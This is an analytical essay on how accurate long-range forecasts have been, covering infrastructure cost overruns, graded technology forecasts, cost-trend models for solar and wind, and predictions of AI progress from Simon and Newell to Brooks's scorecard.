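Deception and selection can reinforce each other. Flyvbjerg calls the result the "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper tend to be those that most underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Either one would also produce larger overruns for railways than for roads if railways face more competition for funds. Separating their effects would require accurate cost figures for rejected projects, but those projects are not built, so their actual costs are unknown. Selection does not explain optimism in official budget forecasts, because governments publish those every year and cannot leave out the years that look bad.

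### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked Flyvbjerg's research, calling its main findings myths. They objected that the sample was unrepresentative, that measuring from the decision to build inflated the overruns, and that changes in scope and complexity explained the overruns better than lying did. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*.

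The two sides measure cost overruns from different budgets largely because they are asking different questions. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the time the government signs the contract, which works for judging builders. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues want to know whether politicians had accurate information when they approved a project, so they need the earlier budget. The earlier budget is also better for studying long-range forecasts, because the later one leaves out the years with the largest errors.

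Flyvbjerg's team agrees that the sample is unrepresentative, because it consists of every project with data they considered reliable. They argue that this makes overruns look smaller than they are, because well-run projects keep better records and managers have reason to hide bad results. This is plausible, but they have not measured the effect. They also argue that their sample is large enough because the results are statistically significant. Significance makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not correct for missing projects.

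The two sides also disagree about how many projects go over budget. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects finished close to their announced costs and that 34% of those in its main database went over budget. The reply points out that the institute measured overruns mainly from the signing of contracts, removed 56 projects with very large overruns, and assumed that projects with no early cost data had no early overrun. Among 51 projects on which the institute collected its own data, 65% went over budget, as did 55 of 58 Australian projects in an earlier study by Love. The reply makes a good case that overruns are common, but the Dutch figure of 55% shows that "nine out of ten" does not hold everywhere.

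The argument about causes is less conclusive. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues accept that bad weather, difficult ground and changes in scope raise costs, but say that planners should expect these problems because they occur on project after project. They see the root cause as planners' bias, whether psychological or political. They are right that an estimate with no allowance for familiar problems is too low. But an average overrun could arise because planners deceived others, because they deceived themselves, or because the projects that went ahead were those that happened to have the lowest estimates.

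Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the Dutch overruns most likely have political explanations. They reason that optimism does not change with the length of the period before construction, whereas a longer period gives promoters more time to add features they left out to win approval. But a longer period also gives residents more time to demand changes that an honest planner did not foresee. The researchers did not investigate the mechanism, and they describe the direction of cause and effect as uncertain.

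### Have overruns shrunk over the decades?

If planners learned from past overruns, later projects should have smaller ones. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl report no decrease over 70 years of transport projects. In the most recent study, *Do projects learn across space and time?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026) examined 23 of the 34 Summer and Winter Olympics held between 1960 and 2024, those for which they found reliable costs. All 23 went over budget, by an average of 159%, and several statistical methods showed no sustained decline in overruns. Montreal in 1976 had the largest overrun, at 720%. Paris in 2024 overran by 115%, despite using existing venues for most events.

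Ansar and colleagues attribute this mainly to cities taking turns as hosts. Each Games has its own organising committee, which disbands afterwards, and the next city starts with a new team in another country. The International Olympic Committee passes on advice but does not run the Games. Organisers have learned practical lessons, such as how to move crowds and improve wheelchair access, but their budgets have not become more accurate.

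With so few Games, however, the sample is too small to rule out a considerable improvement. The standard deviation of the overruns is 160 percentage points, so the averages for the 11 earliest and 12 latest Games would have to differ by more than 130 points to be statistically significant. Even a fall from 200% to 100% would probably go undetected. The researchers also have no figures for any Summer Games between 1976 and 1992.

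The percentage overrun can stay constant even as people learn to build more cheaply, for example when better methods cut both the estimate and the final cost by a fifth. Sponsors who need a low estimate to win approval may also not raise it, even if they know about earlier overruns.

Ansar and colleagues contrast the Olympics with SpaceX, whose 22 missions in their data had an average cost overrun of 1.1%. SpaceX is a permanent organisation that launched 98 flights in 2023, so it gets as many results in a few weeks as the Olympics produce in decades. It also uses a standard design for many missions, which makes costs easier to predict whether or not its forecasters have learned from their errors.

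## Technology forecasts that have come due

A forecast that a technology will arrive in 2000 is harder to grade than a tunnel's budget, because someone must decide what counts as arriving and how many years early or late is close enough. Researchers have graded hundreds of old technology forecasts under different rules and found success rates from 14% to 89%. Cost forecasts are easier to grade, and long cost records let researchers test a forecasting method thousands of times without waiting for new data.

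### Success within 30% of the horizon

The Tauri Group, a consultancy later renamed Bryce, checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of these forecasts and found that only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short horizons did better than long ones. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking further ahead. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) reports that a 2012 extension verified 1,055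 forecasts and again found short-range ones more accurate.

A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990, that meant any date from 1997 to 2003 if the predicted date was 2000, and from 2011 to 2029 if it was 2020. Long-range forecasts therefore had much wider windows but still succeeded less often.

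Open Philanthropy later paid Bryce to study forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. The success rate hardly changed with the forecast horizon. Mullins also estimated how often a blind guess would succeed, assuming the event was equally likely in any year of a 59-year period. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, so a guess would succeed 7/59 of the time, or 12%. A 30-year forecast has a 19-year window, which raises the figure to 32%.

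| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Success rate | Success rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| 21–36 years | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

Mullins concluded that forecasts were no more accurate at one range of horizons than at another. But forecasters beat guessing by 22 percentage points at ten years and by at most 13 points beyond 20 years, so their skill may have declined with longer horizons even if their success rate did not. The size of any decline is uncertain because the 59-year period is arbitrary. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, is not convinced by this model of guessing.

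It is also unclear why about a third of Mullins's long-range forecasts succeeded when only 14% of the earlier ones did. The choice of documents probably matters more than the wider range of subjects, which does not explain the difference because 37% of Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded. In a NASA report that extrapolated measured trends, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded. In a 1964 RAND Corporation study that relied on a panel of experts, fewer than a fifth of 61 did. A sample with more documents like RAND's would have produced a result closer to the earlier one. The RAND study also supplied almost all of Mullins's expert forecasts, so their low success rate, 16% compared with 48% for quantitative trends, may reflect that study more than experts in general.

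### Events that never happened

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for longer horizons. This is weaker evidence against a general optimism about technology than it seems, because graders can measure how early or late an event was only if it happened. After removing 12 outliers, Mullins had 423 forecasts, but only 236 of the events had happened, so the comparison of early and late dates left out the other 187. Fye and colleagues probably left out such events too, because Mullins was one of those colleagues and reused the earlier tests.

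If the 236 dated events were split evenly between early and late, 118 came later than forecast. Counting the 187 missing events as late would make 305 of the 423 forecasts, or 72%, too optimistic. This is an upper limit because some of the 187 forecasts predicted that an existing condition would continue, rather than that something new would arrive. If that condition had ended, the graders did not look for a date.

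The experts in RAND's study expected far more change than occurred. More than 50 years later, only 19 of the 58 events had happened. Those 19 came an average of six years earlier than the experts expected, so counting only the events that happened makes the experts look pessimistic.

Some of the early arrival dates are also doubtful. RAND's panel forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The graders matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and recorded the forecast as coming true 42 years early. Mullins removed this case as an outlier, but the panel may have meant a different weapon.

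Fye and colleagues reported that expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that had happened. They inferred that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's data do not support the inference about experts, because about 67% of the events forecast from quantitative trends had happened, compared with 33% of those forecast by experts.

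### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel grade the forecasts. About 80% of those about computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50%.

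In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) describes how eight judges rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized" or better. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The best forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

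Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between about 1990 and 2010. The forecast would fail if the innovation arrived in 1975 and succeed if it arrived in 2008. Albright's judges would have scored both cases the opposite way.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They listed 25 further innovations as less likely, calling them even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities of up to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the original 100 more than an 83% chance. If so, they were extremely overconfident, and because every forecast was that something would arrive, they were also too optimistic. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so the probabilities they had in mind are uncertain. The forecasts all share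 one horizon, so they can't be used to test whether overconfidence or optimism increases over longer horizons.

Kott and Perconti, who were chief scientist and director of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much better record. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts, usually as true or false but sometimes with partial credit. The average score was 76% overall, 87% for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti again put accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition of an accurate forecast.

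| Study | Forecasts graded | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Short and long | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 10–36 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Judges' average rating "good" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Working system anywhere in the world | 76% |

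Much of the difference comes from the grading. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or begun using one, even experimentally. They had a good reason, since armies may not buy a new weapon in quantity until they need it. But this standard is low for a forecast about how widely people will use a technology. The World Economic Forum's respondents would have met it if they had forecast only that driverless cars would exist by 2025.

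The rate rose further under two looser definitions, to 81% when counting every forecast that was at least half true and to 89% when counting every forecast that pointed to a field of active and promising research. A forecast could meet the last definition even if the technology never worked.

### Why these records teach so little

Open Philanthropy's review concluded that past forecasting exercises provide little evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts are, partly because of vague wording. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1980, forecasters predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but Mullins's team found no source with a figure for that exact year.

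A second difficulty is that most forecasters gave no probabilities. Mullins graded events that forecasters called "likely" or "probable" as if they had said the events would happen. If a forecaster uses "likely" to mean a 65% chance, and 65% of those events happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the grader records a failure rate of 35%. As with the World Economic Forum's survey, readers cannot judge overconfidence without knowing how sure the forecasters were. Kott and Perconti removed such qualifications altogether. They graded a statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well as a statement that it would be available by then.

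Few studies have a useful baseline. Muehlhauser suggests asking educated non-specialists the same questions or extending existing trends, but someone usually has to do this when the original forecasts are made. Kott and Perconti describe one small study whose results can be compared with guessing. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. A person tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

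Forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that the organisers of long-range studies rarely checked the results and seldom had people or methods compete on the same questions. The novelist in Kott and Perconti's sample presumably cared most about telling a good story.

Success rates can be too high when some forecasts cannot be verified. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and 152 of the verified forecasts succeeded. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if every unverified forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded. The true figure may be nearer the lower end if evidence that something happened is easier to find than evidence that it did not, though nobody has tested this.

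Survival can bias the record even more, because people return to old forecasts that turned out well and forget the others. In 2014, newspapers celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no systematic assessment of them. If 1,000 writers each made ten predictions with a 50% chance of coming true, about 11 writers would get at least nine right by luck. A journalist who found only those 11 would conclude that they were skilled forecasters.

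Kott and Perconti counted forecast technologies that did not appear, but not technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them. They acknowledge this omission and consider it more serious than the difficulties of grading. A forecaster who misses an important invention is too pessimistic about progress, but the miss does not lower their score. Lists of forecast inventions therefore cannot show whether people expect too much technological change overall.

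### Cost trends and the range of error

Many of these problems disappear when the forecast is a number that someone measures every year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift is the usual yearly change, and the shock is a random amount with standard deviation σ. Shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage raises the price by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old path.

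To forecast t years ahead, an analyst averages the yearly changes over the past m years and extends that average from today's cost. The t shocks still to come add σ²t to the variance of the error. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong, because it includes the average of m past shocks. Its variance is σ²/m, and extending it over t years multiplies the variance by t². In total,

error variance = σ²(t + t²/m)

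Farmer and Lafond estimate σ at about 0.15 for solar modules. With 20 years of data, 95% of actual costs should fall within the following ranges.

| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks (in units of σ²) | Variance from the estimated drift (in units of σ²) | 95% range, as a factor above or below the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 3.1 |
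| 20 | 20 | 20 | 6.4 |

These figures assume that the analyst knows σ. If the analyst has to estimate it from the same 20 years, the factors rise to about 1.38 at one year and 3.4 at ten.

The method has no bias, since the actual cost is as likely to be above the forecast as below it at every horizon. An analyst who states the correct range is also calibrated at every horizon, so error alone is not evidence that long-range forecasters are optimistic or overconfident. They become overconfident if they don't widen their ranges enough as the horizon grows. An analyst who used the one-year range for a ten-year forecast would capture the actual cost only about 40% of the time. A more careful analyst who allowed for future shocks but treated the estimated drift as exact would give 95% ranges that contained the actual cost 89% of the time at ten years and 83% at twenty.

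As with arrival dates, averaging cost errors can make an unbiased method look optimistic, because a cost three times the forecast is a larger error in dollars than a cost one-third of the forecast. In the solar example, actual costs would average 1% above the forecast at one year, 18% above at ten and 57% above at 20. Comparing the logarithms of forecast and actual costs avoids this problem.

Farmer and Lafond found that shocks also tend to persist, so one year of unusually fast progress often follows another, which makes long-range forecasts less certain. If half of each year's shock carried over into the next year, and yearly changes were as variable as before, the ten-year factor would rise from 3.1 to about 4.4.

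### Thousands of tests without waiting

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts, in which an analyst forecasts a past period using only data available before it. For each technology, they started in an early year, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record. Then they moved the starting year forward by one and repeated the process. A 34-year record of solar costs yields 406 forecasts. The 53 technologies, which included transistors and beer, yielded 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

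Technologies differ in how much their costs fluctuate, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the size that the formula predicted for that technology and horizon. If the model is right, these scaled errors should all follow the same distribution. They fit this prediction well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for persistent shocks. The result is impressive because it covers many industries and horizons, and because Farmer and Lafond could not fit the model to the years they were forecasting.

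The 6,391 forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Forecasts for the same technology made in 1990 and 1991 about 2005 share most of the same shocks. Technologies with longer records also contribute more forecasts. The cost of milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of them, or about a fifth. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond used simulated data to allow for these problems when testing statistical significance, and they report that removing particular technologies did not change the basic results.

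Bias from the choice of technologies is harder to correct. The study began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would be dropped. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that improved, not for every technology that once looked promising.

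Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, or about $0.91 in 2020 dollars, and their costs had been falling by about 10% a year. At that rate, the price would have reached roughly $0.33 in 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the actual price as about $0.26. The comparison is rough because the 2013 and 2023 prices come from different datasets, but the trend forecast was only modestly too pessimistic, and the actual price was well within its ten-year range.

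### Which way the errors run

Meng and colleagues (2021) found that experts had been too pessimistic about solar costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer argue that forecasters could have foreseen the fall in costs much earlier by extending past trends, and that the few who did so received little attention. Hindcasts across many technologies support the case for extending trends better than solar power alone could, because with hindsight it is easy to pick a trend that continued.

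Forecasters in the United States made the opposite mistake about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts there underestimated its cost by roughly a factor of three for several decades. An unbiased forecaster could easily make one error of that size over ten years, but repeating it in the same direction for decades suggests either bias or a failure to learn from past costs. Forecasters had chances to learn, because plants opened throughout the period.

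Extending a trend can also make a forecast too optimistic, as with wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If each part costs 50 today, the total of 100 is falling by 2% a year. An analyst who extends that rate expects a total of 82 in ten years and 60 in 25. If each part follows its own trend, the totals will be 83 and 68. The error is barely noticeable at ten years but more than a tenth of the cost at 25, because the part that isn't getting cheaper makes up a growing share of the total.

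For this reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the components separately. They expect electricity from wind to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off at around $35. For solar, where both the modules and the other costs have fallen by 12% a year since 1990, they expect about $8 in 2050. But they note that solar and wind can't keep growing at their current rates, at which they would supply all useful energy by about 2036. If costs fall with cumulative production instead of with time, slower growth would leave solar at $12–15 in 2050.

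Developers of carbon-capture and hydrogen projects have been too optimistic, and less capacity has opened on schedule than they planned. This does not contradict the solar record, because the solar experts were estimating the cost of a product that many companies mass-produce. A company that announces a hydrogen plant is describing its own plan, often while still looking for funding or customers, and has some of the same reasons for optimism as the sponsor of a railway.

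A company may announce a plant without expecting it to open on time, so an announcement isn't necessarily a forecast. Suppose ten companies each announce a plant for 2030, and each privately thinks its plant has a 30% chance of opening on time. If three plants open on time, the companies' estimates were well calibrated, but an analyst who expected all ten to open would have been far too optimistic. Researchers would need the companies' private probabilities to learn whether the companies misjudge their own prospects, and companies rarely publish those.

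## Long-range predictions about AI made from 1957 to 2018

Since the 1950s, scientists have predicted when computers would match human abilities, often decades ahead, and many of the predicted dates have now passed. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. Later ones were too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether they were about general intelligence, a single task or the widespread use of a product.

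### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

In a 1957 speech, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years, quoted in full in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The first was that a computer would be the "world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so this took 40 years instead of ten. The delay was obvious long before then, since even in the early 1980s, according to *ComputerChess History*, only the best computers played at master level.

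The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Exactly when this came true depends on what counts as important and how much help people may give. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the prediction has come true by any of these standards, but decades late.

The other two predictions are too vague to grade. One was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon and Newell did not say how many critics, and they mentioned in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's music aesthetically interesting. The other was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". This could hardly fail if taken literally, since psychologists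 already stated many of their theories in words.

### Human-level machines within a generation

Simon also wrote that machines would be capable, within 20 years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this claim to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960, so its deadline was 1980. Machines could not do this by 1980, and in late 2026 robots still cannot do many kinds of physical work. In mid-2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he knew of no robot that could reliably help an elderly person out of bed or onto the toilet.

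Simon's claim was less extreme in context, because he expected people to keep an advantage over machines in manual work in rough surroundings, in face-to-face services and in some kinds of problem-solving. His date was much too early, but he was right that rough surroundings would be especially hard for machines.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. He described the machine a little differently each time, but his central date moved 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

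The most extreme forecast from this period may not be genuine. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser doubted the article's accuracy because he found several errors in it, including Alan Turing's first name given as "Ronald". Cautious scientists are easy to overlook because they seldom gave dates. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that simulating the brain's nerve cells had a long-range future, but he expected no spectacular results for a decade or two.

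A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, reported in Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The first group's forecast had proved wrong by 1992 and the second's by 2022. The third group was right that it would take more than 50 years, but its forecast had no end date, so no later arrival could prove it wrong.

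It is debatable whether such a machine exists in late 2026. AI is better than almost everyone at mathematics, but it can't do household jobs that most adults find easy. Like the World Economic Forum's survey, the poll did not ask respondents how sure they were.

The median answer in Michie's poll was about 50 years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares it with six public predictions made before 1980, all of which gave less than 30 years. This suggests that people who made public predictions were more optimistic than their colleagues. The comparison is rough because the poll apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years.

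### Why AI always seemed 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% probability year if the forecaster gave one.

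Just over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, with 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts in this range. This widely repeated finding rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column used for this comparison recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument. It did not record who was an expert, and several people, including Good and Brooks, were counted in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

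| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Of the groups, those trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest. They may have known more than the others, or chosen the work because they were optimistic. The overall cluster partly reflects whose predictions the researchers found. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the 65 predictions in a cleaned version of the dataset to the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011–2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

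Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of that date, nine or ten would have fallen in that range. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

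A forecast that AI is "20 years away" goes unchecked if people keep renewing it. Suppose an expert says in 1980 that AI will arrive in 2000, in 1990 that it will arrive in 2010, and in 2000 that it will arrive in 2020. By the time the first forecast comes due, the expert has replaced it twice. A journalist who asks only for the latest forecast will never find one that has failed, but someone who kept the first could score it in 2000.

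Armstrong and Sotala mention that forecasters may choose a date 15 to 25 years away because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their current careers. However, an honest forecaster could also keep saying 20 years. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median remaining wait stays at 20 years until it arrives, with a one-in-eight chance of waiting more than 60. Most forecasters do not know the yearly chance, so each year without AI should make them expect a longer wait. Signs of progress should make them expect a shorter one, and the two effects could roughly cancel.

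The dataset also contains 15 predictions that had already failed, and their predicted waits for AI were similar to those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions would fail too. AI Impacts points out that short forecasts fail first, which distorts the comparison. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2005, two 10-year forecasts and one 20-year forecast would have failed. Their average wait is about 13 years, although the average for all nine forecasts is 20. If the failed forecasts still resembled the whole collection, newer forecasters must have predicted shorter waits than older ones did.

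Forecasters can make nearer predictions on the way to a distant one, as Armstrong and Sotala credit the inventor Ray Kurzweil with doing. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has predictions for 2009 and 2019. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes it as one of five case studies. Kurzweil has also predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. That forecast is not yet due, but it looks more likely to prove cautious than optimistic. Brooks, who is usually sceptical about AI, thought the chatbots of 2022 had already gone well beyond such comparisons with humans, though not consistently.

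### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave probabilities for when AI would be able to do various narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and writing a hit song. One grader scored these forecasts in early 2023. The researchers had expected AI to be able to do nine of the tasks by then, and the grader counted ten. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come sooner by the same factor (0.29), so they seem to have had no strong bias in either direction.

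This result depends on a few difficult grading decisions. An AI had beaten 99.8% of human players at the video game StarCraft II, but not the best ones. After a discussion with readers, the grader changed this milestone from reached to not reached. The grader also accepted that ChatGPT could explain the moves in a game. Also counting Microsoft's new Bing chatbot would have raised the total to 11 and worsened the researchers' score to 0.24, barely better than always predicting 50%. Readers also disagreed about whether AI could translate as well as a bilingual person or write a high-school essay that would earn high marks.

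The researchers had forecast when each task would be feasible, whether or not anyone attempted it, but the grader could count only what laboratories had publicly achieved. Grading of this kind makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were. For example, the researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat people at the game Angry Birds by 2023, and no laboratory had shown this, probably because none had seriously tried.

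Some milestones came earlier than forecast. The median forecast for answering open-ended questions was ten years, or 2026, but chatbots were doing this by early 2023. Progress has also settled some of the disputes over whether a milestone had been reached. The grader had counted writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks as not yet achieved, but chatbots can clearly do this as of late 2026.

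How the survey phrased its questions also affected the answers. Researchers gave a median of ten years for a 50% chance that AI could write a hit song, but when asked for the chance that it could do so within ten years, they gave a median of only 27.5%. *2022 ai expert survey results* reports the same effect in a later survey, where the combined forecast for human-level AI was 29 years among people asked for a number of years and 46 among those asked for probabilities. Researchers can therefore look optimistic or cautious about the same technology depending on which question the grader uses.

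### Brooks's yearly scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions with target dates about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, so that even his long-range predictions would have a short feedback delay. In mid-2026 he gave early verdicts on seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028, which left 19 open. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic overall.

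Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which makes them easier to get right. If he says that a robot for elderly care will come no earlier than 2028, he will be right if it arrives in 2029, in 2090 or never. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every technology would have an almost perfect record for decades. Brooks also predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, which is riskier. For example, he predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks this prediction is in "grave danger".

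Brooks grades his own predictions, and other graders might disagree with him. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts this as correct because of large language models, although they are a form of deep learning. He also predicted that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and he judged this too optimistic because language models lacked a lasting memory. Some chatbots could store details from earlier conversations by that year, so a more lenient grader might have marked the prediction as correct.

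The most important disputed case is Brooks's 2018 prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he did not count it because remote staff sometimes advise the cars and the cars do not always stop exactly where passengers want. Most passengers would probably call the service driverless, and by that standard his forecast was at least seven years too pessimistic.

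Brooks did accept remote help when grading another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. He judged the prediction correct because Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, and he did not believe it could then grow fivefold in a single year. His verdict came about 18 months early and is probably right. It could still be wrong, because Waymo has since announced plans for about five times as many vehicles by the end of 2027, though it could use many of them in cities it already serves.

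### Promised dates for self-driving cars

Brooks also tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives made in or before 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none had come true. If each executive had given a date with a 50% chance of being met and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all 18 failing would be about 1 in 260,000. But the predictions all depended on progress in the same technology, so the 18 failures are closer to one large error than to 18 independent ones. A more lenient grader might count some predictions about early services as correct, since people near Phoenix could hail driverless minivans from 2020.

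Such promises also fail for reasons other than long horizons. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's robotaxi service in Austin, which had started with 30 vehicles, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. By November the plan was only to double the fleet, and the cars still carried a Tesla employee to intervene if necessary. Waymo had promised to add two cities in 2025, and it did. Both companies were forecasting less than a year ahead and would soon get feedback, so their different results had more to do with how they set their targets than with feedback delay.

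### How the error depends on the period and the target

The forecasts fall into a rough pattern.

| Target | Forecasts from 1957–1972 | Forecasts from 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Public forecasts too optimistic by decades | Mostly not due yet |
| One task | Chess forecast 30 years too optimistic | Researchers about right up to early 2023 |
| Wide deployment | – | Executives too optimistic, Brooks probably right about 50 cities |

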